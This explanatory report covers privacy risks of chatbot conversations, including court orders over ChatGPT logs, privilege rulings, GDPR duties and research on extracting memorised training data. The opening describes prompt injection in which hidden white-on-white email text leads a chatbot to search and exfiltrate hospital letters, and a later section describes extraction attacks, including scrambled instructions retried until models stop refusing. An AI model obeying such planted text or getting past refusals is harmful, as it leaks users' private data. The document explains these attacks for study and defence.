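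Suppose the patient has connected her email to a chatbot. An attacker sends her a message containing instructions in white text on a white background. She doesn't notice them, but the chatbot reads them when she asks for a summary of her inbox. It may treat them as part of its task and search her mail for hospital letters. If it can also send out what it finds, for example by email or through a request to a web address the attacker controls, the attacker gets the letters while she gets her summary and sees nothing wrong.

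Web pages can carry the same instructions. The Hacker News (2025) describes flaws in which ChatGPT picked them up from comments under an article it was summarising, or from an obscure website in its search results. Tenable, the security company that found the flaws, points out that users who have connected no accounts may still be at risk, because ChatGPT's memory may contain private facts about them.

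Radware, another security company, demonstrated a data theft attack it called ZombieAgent against ChatGPT, including Deep Research, its agent for long research tasks. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the attack used ChatGPT's connections to outside accounts together with its memory. The victim did not have to click on anything. The attacker could use an email to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could keep working in later conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025, and no victim has been publicly identified.

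Such repairs usually block one route through which data can leak. Check Point Research later found another, a hidden channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code that could leak conversation data without the user's knowledge. Companies can also make the assistant ask before it sends anything, although people tire of approving requests. Users who connect a mailbox for one task and disconnect it afterwards expose less data to hidden instructions.

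## Court orders, police requests and regulators

A court can order a provider to hand over stored chats, and police can demand them with a warrant, even if the provider's systems have no security flaw. Providers' privacy policies allow for both.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had used millions of its articles without permission to build their models. Other news publishers, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, later sued too. The publishers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and the best evidence of that is the conversations of users who are not involved in the case.

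In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might be evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to keep all logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

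OpenAI objected the next day that the order forced it to disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted conversations would add little to the tens of billions it still had. Wang replied that if, for example, a user found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then deleted the chats after hearing about the lawsuit, the remaining conversations would understate the copying.

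OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, and lost in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is plausible, but OpenAI reasonably objected that no evidence justified so broad an order. The order also covered people who had deleted questions about an illness or a divorce.

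OpenAI told customers that the order covered its free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with ZDR. When affected users deleted a chat, it disappeared from their history but stayed on OpenAI's servers.

The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep new chats from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. A chat that an American user deleted in July 2025 may therefore still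 exist.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, and says it must decompress them before it can search them. OpenAI and the publishers therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the sample as random, covering December 2022 to November 2024 and excluding business and API customers.

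OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but in October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million. Wang granted the request in November and refused to reconsider in December.

In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI called this one of the largest transfers of private information that an American district court had ever ordered. It mainly argued that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after de-identification removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had allowed the Times to withhold its own chat logs. The publishers and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were particularly relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and text matching, and to describe the rest with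 statistics.

Wang considered all 20 million conversations relevant. Those that reproduce articles bear on the publishers' claims, and the rest bear on OpenAI's defence because they show how else people use ChatGPT. This is a good answer to OpenAI's percentages, since a company that argues that most use of its product is harmless can expect its opponents to ask for the evidence. But it does not explain why statistics would not have been enough, and OpenAI complained that none of the orders had even acknowledged its proposal.

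Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that he relied on the reduced sample size, the de-identification of the logs, and a protective order restricting what the publishers could do with them. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their communications to the company, whereas the callers did not know anyone else was listening.

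De-identification is the weakest of the three safeguards. The depressed farmer in Saskatchewan whom Zaman and Hoque describe would be recognisable even without a name. The protective order does more because it restricts the logs to the lawyers and experts in the case. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, and describes access controls designed to stop the Times copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. The users had no chance to object. Nissenbaum's framework allows for disclosures required by law, but they still need a justification when the people concerned are not parties to the dispute.

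Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. That is a little unfair, since many users want a saved history, but OpenAI could hand over conversations from 2022 only because it still had them. Other providers face the same demands. Anthropic agreed to produce five million prompts and answers in a music publishers' case.

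### The request for sanctions

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and news articles.

On 9 July the publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. Their allegations include the following:

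- OpenAI told the court in 2024 and 2025 that it could not readily search its training data or chat logs, but a company witness, Vincent Monaco, contradicted this under oath in April 2026.
- OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and went on deleting some after the May 2025 order.
- It replaced millions of the conversations they had chosen for the sample, then removed so much text from the rest that the sample was "unusable".

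The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduces their work. They also want the court to tell the jury this and to make OpenAI pay their legal costs.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports a further allegation that matters more for privacy. The publishers say that before the lawsuit OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it used internally to check for copying. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the accusations blatantly false and said the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite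 history".

In September all three companies asked the court to decide the case without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were still waiting for a ruling in early November. OpenAI's list of events, updated at the end of October, includes no decision on sanctions, though the list is selective.

The dispute over the "unusable" sample also shows how hard it is to protect users' privacy while preserving evidence. OpenAI has to remove more than names to keep the chats private, but if it removes everything sensitive, the publishers can no longer tell what the user asked for.

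Court files are among the best records of what a provider stores, because witnesses testify under oath and opponents check their answers. Without them, outsiders would know little about OpenAI's offline archive. The files contain much less about the people in the logs, such as whether an expert reviewing the sample recognised anyone.

### The Tumbler Ridge records

Conversations can also become public through court files. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging negligence. The plaintiffs had her ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI wanted the court to keep sealed.

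On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in Northern California, refused. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she set the release for 8 December and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making weapons and explosives. In American courts, a party that wants to seal records like these has to give specific, compelling reasons, and Corley found that OpenAI had not:

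- OpenAI pointed to the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy.
- It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed the sealing.
- It relied on the Stored Communications Act, but did not show that the act applies to ChatGPT.

Corley also refused the plaintiffs' own request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the chatbot's responses to a user who described herself as a struggling minor are central to the case.

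Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots also matters in civil cases. The 1986 act forbids certain communications companies to disclose what their customers write, with listed exceptions, which is why someone in a civil lawsuit generally cannot get the contents of an opponent's emails directly from Google. If the act does not cover chatbots, an opponent in a divorce or employment dispute could try to get chats from the provider, though the provider could still resist on other grounds. Corley decided only that OpenAI had not made its case, so another provider might succeed with better arguments.

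Her ruling is a poor guide to how courts would treat an ordinary user, because Van Rootselaar was dead, magazine articles had already quoted many of her conversations, and the court had a strong public interest to consider.

### Warrants, reports to police and transparency figures

OpenAI's published policy requires a search warrant or its equivalent before the company gives police the contents of chats. A subpoena, which is easier to obtain, is enough for account details such as a name or email address. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known American warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user by his prompts. The user, the suspected administrator of a child abuse site, had told an undercover agent what he had typed into ChatGPT.

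Police can sometimes obtain chatbot conversations from a user's own documents and devices, without going to the provider. When FBI agents arrested the American financier Bradley Heppner in a fraud case in November 2025, they searched his home and seized documents and devices containing about 31 records of his conversations with Claude. A provider's deletion policy does not affect copies that users save themselves.

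OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and most people's chats are unlikely to reach the police this way. But the count excludes civil lawsuits, where a single order covered 20 million conversations, and chats that police find on a suspect's laptop. Warrants can also stay sealed for months or years, so the public record lags behind.

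Providers send far more reports to the authorities than they receive requests from them. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to police. OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. The number of reports depends on how many people use ChatGPT, which features let them upload images, and how well OpenAI's software detects abuse, so the increase does not show that abuse rose eightyfold.

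Companies mostly set their own policies on reporting threats of violence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a conversation to police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, it had banned the account of Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge shooter, without alerting the police, and she opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised better detection of people who return after a ban, and procedures for referring threats to police.

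Such procedures let a company employee pass a conversation to police without a warrant, and the company sets the threshold for doing so. They are hard to object to after a mass shooting. However, a user writing a violent novel or describing an intrusive thought cannot know how close the text comes to the threshold, and nobody outside the companies can count the false alarms.

### Chatbots and legal privilege

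People often ask chatbots about their legal problems. Attorney-client privilege protects conversations with a lawyer, so the other side cannot demand to see them. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that Heppner's conversations with a chatbot had no such protection, and described the ruling as apparently the first on the question in the United States.

Prosecutors accuse Heppner of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he has pleaded not guilty. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. The lawyers had not told him to do so. Jed Rakoff, the federal judge in Manhattan, gave three reasons for letting prosecutors read the reports:

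- Claude is not a lawyer, and a conversation between two non-lawyers is not privileged.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer, since Claude disclaims giving it. Rakoff considered this the closest question.

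Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also rejected work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own and the reports did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. He added that Heppner had given up the privilege on any confidential legal advice he shared with Claude and Anthropic.

Rakoff supported his view of confidentiality with Stein's ruling on the 20 million logs, made six weeks earlier. That ruling concerned whether publishers could see anonymised chats, whereas Rakoff was deciding whether prosecutors could read a named man's. His reading of Anthropic's policy is open to question. He cited the February 2025 version, from before Anthropic made training on consumer chats the default. The policy did allow disclosure in litigation, but so do the terms of ordinary email services, and emailing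 a lawyer isn't generally thought to give up the privilege. Rakoff's first reason would have been enough without the second.

A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result on 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare the case. The judge refused to make the plaintiff hand over the material, treating the chatbot as a tool and not a person to whom someone discloses secrets.

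The two outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning behind them. American civil rules protect material that people prepare for their own lawsuits, and someone without a lawyer has to prepare it themselves. Commentators disagree about whether typing into a chatbot counts as telling someone. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* supports Rakoff's view. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call his ruling flawed and worry that it will discourage people from using AI to get legal help. They ask whether a defendant who talks to a lawyer through an AI translator would lose the privilege too.

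Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the case as a rule that any use of AI gives up privilege. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. A law firm using a business account with a confidentiality agreement would also have a better answer to his second reason. Someone who asks a free chatbot about an arrest, without a lawyer telling them to, would have neither argument.

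### Privacy lawsuits against OpenAI

Users have also sued over leaks they say OpenAI caused. One ChatGPT user alleges that the company disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. Bekos and colleagues' audit of trackers on chat websites makes such a claim plausible, but it cannot show what happened to her queries.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge in San Diego to dismiss her suit. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), it argues that she consented to terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. This defence is common in American privacy cases and may well succeed in law, but it is a weak description of what users know. King and colleagues showed that the terms are hard to find, and a person who clicks "agree" may expect her questions to reach a hosting company but not an advertiser.

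OpenAI's broad permission to disclose chats is also in tension with its position in the Times case, where it called users' chats highly private and fought to keep them from outsiders. The two positions don't contradict each other, because people can accept some recipients and not others. But Rakoff relied on a similar clause in Anthropic's policy to find that Heppner had no expectation of confidentiality. Such clauses protect a company from claims by its users, but they also weaken the users' objections when someone else seeks their chats.

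Two other ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over human review of chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegation that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about how private their chats were. OpenAI's terms do mention human review, so the case may depend largely on how clearly they disclose it. The complaint gives only one side's account, and such suits often settle before anyone has to produce evidence, in which case the public never learns whether the allegations were true.

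### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any prompt that contains information about an identifiable person. People acting for purely personal purposes are exempt, so a patient who pastes her own hospital letter into a chatbot has no duties under the law, but the provider does.

| Duty | What it means for the letter |
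|---|---|
| A legal basis | The provider needs a separate justification for each use, such as answering, checking for abuse and training |
| Stricter rules for health data | It usually needs her explicit consent or another specific exception |
| Limits on purpose and storage | It may not reuse the letter for an incompatible purpose or keep it longer than it needs to |
| Transparency | It must explain who receives the letter and why |
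| Users' rights | She can ask for a copy or for deletion, and can object to some uses |
| Security and breach reports | It must protect the letter, and generally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Contractors and transfers | It needs contracts with companies that handle the letter for it, and safeguards if the letter leaves Europe |

When the medical secretary pastes in the same letter, the hospital is responsible. It needs a contract that requires the provider to act only on the hospital's instructions, and a personal account does not come with one.

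The GDPR may also explain why OpenAI's agreement with the publishers excluded European chats, though the agreement doesn't include an explanation. The regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, with an exception for legal claims, and restricts data transfers based solely on a foreign court order.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, published a guide to privacy risks in language models in April 2025. Isabel Barberá wrote it for the board's programme of outside experts, so it is advice and not a binding interpretation. It covers the life of a system, asks organisations to rate how likely and how serious each risk is, and works through examples that include a customer service chatbot. It can help a company building such a chatbot, but it gives patients no new rights. In an earlier opinion, from December 2024, the board said that models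 trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to show that the chance of extracting the data is insignificant.

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not informed people properly and had no adequate age checks. It also found that OpenAI had failed to notify the authority of the March 2023 bug that exposed chat titles. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy for the period. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

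The Italian authority also fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly for processing users' data without a legal basis. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that European law did not apply to it.

In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator reported that DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. Users could not have learned this from DeepSeek's privacy policy. DeepSeek said the transfers were meant to improve security and the user experience, and it stopped sending the prompts that month. Regulators can demand explanations that researchers and users cannot, but they usually examine a company only after something has raised suspicion.

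## Experiments on whether models repeat their training text

Many people fear that a password they type into a chatbot today will appear in a stranger's answer tomorrow. Memorisation cannot work that quickly, because a model's weights change only when the provider trains a new version. For a stranger to learn the password from a later model, five things have to happen:

1. The provider selects the chat for training.
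2. The password survives the filters that remove personal details.
3. The model memorises it.
4. Someone writes a prompt that makes the model produce it.
5. That person recognises it as real, among all the plausible details that chatbots invent.

A user's chats can leak through training only if every step of the process succeeds. The provider's terms and the user's settings mostly determine whether the chats are selected for training, and experiments can test much of the rest. Researchers have run these experiments mainly on web pages, books and planted secrets, because outsiders have no collection of users' chats that they know a deployed model trained on.

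### Memorisation and extraction

Extraction means prompting a model until it reproduces text it has memorised. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, define this in a way that a program can check. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model receives the first four words and its most likely continuation is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

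*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "discoverable" memorisation, which an auditor who has the training text finds by giving the model the true beginning of a passage, from "extractable" memorisation, which an attacker can obtain without the training data. A former partner who remembers how a hospital letter begins falls between these cases, because they know part of the text but not the rest.

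A model's output can match its training text without memorisation, since a fluent model can complete a stock phrase it has never seen in exactly that form. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring how readily a model produces comparable text from outside its training data, and counting a training sequence as memorised only if the model produces it clearly more readily than that.

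### The exposure score

An exact-match test misses a secret that the model has only partly memorized. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a finer measure called exposure. The tester plants a canary such as "my code is 482915" in the training data and trains the model. The tester then calculates the probability the model assigns to the sentence with each possible code, and sorts the codes from most to least probable. Exposure is calculated from the true code's rank, which is its position in this list.

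exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit code has a million possible values, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure | What it means for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits | The first guess is right |
| 1,000 | 19.9 − 10 = about 10 bits | The attacker needs 1,000 guesses |
| 500,000 | 19.9 − 18.9 = 1 bit | The model is no help |

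Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the secret. The maximum exposure depends on how many secrets are possible, so an exposure of about 13 is a complete leak for a four-digit code but a partial one for a six-digit code.

A model may not output a secret even if the secret has a rank of 1. In one test, Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data. The trained model ranked that sentence first among a billion alternatives, but when it generated a continuation of "The random number is" one digit at a time, its most likely next digit was 0, so an ordinary user would not have found the number. A search program, however, found a nine-digit canary of this kind with about 100,000 queries.

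The researchers also looked for real secrets. They trained small models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a collapsed American energy company, after a regulator had made the emails public. Their program recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers in the emails. Each model learned from only a few megabytes of text, which makes memorising a rare number much easier than it would be with a large training set.

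Their test of Google's Smart Compose is closer to a chatbot user's situation. Smart Compose suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, and Google had trained it on the messages of millions of people. The researchers inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. Canaries that appeared very rarely left no measurable trace, and those that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the search program to extract them. This is good evidence that a very large training set makes a single secret harder to extract, though Smart Compose was tiny compared with today's models.

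### Repetition, size and prompt length

In 2022 Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured memorisation in models whose training data were public, chiefly the GPT-Neo family. Three things increased it:

- **Model size.** With ten times as many weights, a model reproduced a further 19 percentage points of the test sample.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times in the training data, and did so far more often when it appeared hundreds of times.
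- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of sequences when it received 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when it received 450.

These percentages come from a sample that deliberately favoured repeated text. The largest model had memorised at least 1% of its full training data. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's correct completions came from memorisation rather than good guessing.

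*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models also repeat more personal details word for word, and that, of these details, models repeat email addresses most often.

A password shared in only one chat can still appear many times in the training data. A developer may turn each reply into a separate training example that includes everything said before it, so a password pasted at the start of a conversation with twenty replies could appear twenty times. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) identifies this repetition as a cause of memorisation in chatbots built for particular tasks. Without any starting clue, up to 67% of the single values its method extracted, such as names, were genuine, compared with at most 26% of the complete records of what a user had asked for. With part of the record as a clue, the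 best results rose to 100% for single values and over 70% for more complete records, so an attacker who already knows something about the victim has a large advantage.

### Training text from ChatGPT and other deployed models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues carried out the best-known extraction of training data from a deployed chatbot. They asked the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often began producing unrelated text, a small part of which was an exact copy of training data. With $200 of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters.

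The researchers identified copies by comparing ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of public web text and counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. In a check of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, including a real person's email signature with contact information. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% did. The method could confirm only text that was already on the web, so it could not have shown whether ChatGPT had also repeated a sentence from somebody's private chat.

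The attack did not work on the other deployed models they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. Newer attacks have used other methods. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. If a model refused, they tried many versions of the instruction with odd capitals and swapped letters until one worked.

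| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Scrambled instructions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

All four models are now several generations old, and these figures come from the best single runs. For most of the books Ahmed and colleagues tried, they recovered 10% or less, and they had picked books that another model was known to have memorised. A famous novel appears in many copies and quotations online, while a hospital letter does not, so a patient can infer little about her own risk from this result. The experiments show that refusals and output filters in commercial products had not removed memorised text.

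Further training can make a model reproduce memorised text that it otherwise would not. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-4o with fine-tuned versions, which had extra training on a smaller collection of text. Given a plot summary, the ordinary model wrote its own version of the passage, but a fine-tuned one reproduced long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that the recovered text came from the model's earlier training, not the fine-tuning data. Training a model to behave like a chatbot can therefore hide memorised text without deleting it.

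### Training on conversations

Providers use example conversations in a later stage of a chatbot's training. Users' chats already have that form, so experiments on this stage are more relevant to those chats than experiments on books.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with only the hidden marker that tells a chatbot where the user's words begin. The models then generated user questions, many of which closely resembled questions in the training data. In one case, a model reproduced an arithmetic question almost exactly but with different multiple-choice options.

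A letter-by-letter comparison would have missed such near-copies, and Barbero and colleagues estimate that it undercounts them at least tenfold. Their looser test, which compares meaning, suits their concern that competitors could copy valuable training material. It would overcount leaked passwords, because a password with two wrong characters is useless. But a close paraphrase of a description of someone's illness or divorce could be as harmful as an exact copy. The method does not directly work on closed services such as ChatGPT, where users cannot control the markers.

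In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) have since found that whether a model repeats its training text depends heavily on what its input already contains during training. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The training data included 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference number that always appeared in the chatbot's answer. In some runs the customer's message also contained the number, and in others it had "[redacted]" in its place.

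The model hardly memorised the number when it was visible in the message. After 64 repetitions, the median exposure was below 1.2, out of a maximum of 13.3. When the number was missing from the message, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. This is probably because training corrected the model only for errors in its answers, so when the answer was in the message, the model learned to copy it instead of memorising the number. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed this by putting a different number in the message, which the model copied every time.

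This is reassuring for the patient, since the chatbot's answer mostly repeats details from a letter it can see. But the protection is weaker in two cases. If the provider also trains the model to predict her messages, the model has to predict her date of birth without having seen it first. And if a filter removes a detail from her message but misses it in the answer, it creates the conditions in which the model memorised best.

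The same experiments also show that such measurements depend heavily on the training setup. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the model memorized canaries that appeared late in training more strongly than early ones. When the learning rate fell during training, this often reversed. Adding other, more frequent canaries to the same run raised the median exposure of canaries that appeared four times from 3.4 to the maximum. A provider that planted a few canaries and found no trace of them therefore could not conclude that its users' secrets were equally safe.

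### Personal details in hospital records

Hospitals sometimes fine-tune models on patient records for tasks that do not require patients' names. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models learn the names anyway. They used 26,306 German discharge summaries and 2,553 pathology reports from a Munich hospital, along with invented financial documents. The names appeared only in the training inputs, not in the outputs the models were trained to produce.

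The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the record and checked whether it produced the name. In another test, they also supplied the name's first letter. The smallest model, with a billion weights, produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning on the discharge summaries and 91 times afterwards, but only 15 different names in each case. A model that has never seen the records can evidently get some names right, perhaps because the names are common or appear earlier in the same text. After fine-tuning, the number of different names rose slightly for the medium-sized model, from 22 to 25, and fell for the largest, from 41 to 29.

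The evidence for a leak was stronger when Szep and colleagues counted any name from the records, even if it belonged to a different patient. Without the first-letter clue, the medium-sized model's count went from 945 to 4,803. Such output could reveal that a person with a rare surname had been a patient, but it would not reliably connect that person to an illness.

How often a name appeared in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorised them only when the researchers made each training step much larger. This partly agrees with the OpenAI experiments, in which repetition had little effect unless the task required the model to supply the secret.

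### The number of attempts an attacker needs

An attacker can ask the same question thousands of times, so testing with a single attempt can underestimate the risk. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) measure the risk by the expected number of attempts an attacker needs. They write this number as 2^b, so b = 0 means the first attempt succeeds and b = 32 means about four billion attempts.

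They estimate b from the model's ranking of possible next tokens. If the right token has rank 10, a user who can adjust how the service picks words has at most a one in ten chance of getting it at that step. These probabilities multiply along the text. For a six-digit code in which each digit is a token of rank 10, the chance is at most one in a million per attempt, and b is about 19.9. A high b therefore indicates lower risk, unlike a high exposure score.

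The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the attacker knows all the text before the secret and always chooses the best settings, which a real attacker could not do without knowing the secret. The researchers also tested open models, not commercial APIs. Still, their results show why asking a model once, with fixed settings, can miss text that an attacker could get.

Liu and colleagues estimated that, within about four billion attempts, an attacker could get the original version of the open model Llama 3.1 to reproduce 20% of the passages in a collection of books. The share fell to 0.4% after developers trained the model to follow instructions and then to avoid repeating text word for word. To make extraction harder, a provider can also limit the settings that API users may change and block accounts that send long series of similar probes.

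### Differential privacy

All these tests can miss something, so researchers also want a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method. Differential privacy offers one. Training is differentially private if a model trained with the patient's letter and one trained without it would be so alike that nobody could learn much about whether the letter was included. To achieve this, the provider limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each change.

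Formally, a training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds. With ε = 1, the limit is a factor of e, about 2.7. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit code from a model trained without the chat, training on the chat raises that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ.

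The same factor matters more for facts that are easy to guess. An attacker who would otherwise guess a diagnosis correctly 20% of the time could be right up to 54% of the time. The guarantee also weakens when the secret appears in several records, because ε adds up across them. If ten records contain the code, the limit becomes e^10, or about 22,000, and the attacker's chance of guessing it could rise to about 2%. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the provider treats a single message or a user's entire history as one record.

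Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted a nine-digit number in a small model's training text and measured the model's test loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

| Training | Test loss | Exposure of the planted number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.17 | 31.0 (an estimate, slightly above the true maximum of 30) |
| Private, ε = 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, ε = 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
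| Private, ε = 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private, ε = 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

At an ε close to 1, the model's loss was 36% higher than with ordinary training, and private training took 10 to 100 times as long. Even an ε of a billion, which provides no theoretical guarantee, nearly eliminated memorisation. A provider that wanted to stop models repeating rare secrets might therefore get most of the benefit by adding a little noise, with a smaller drop in quality but no guarantee.

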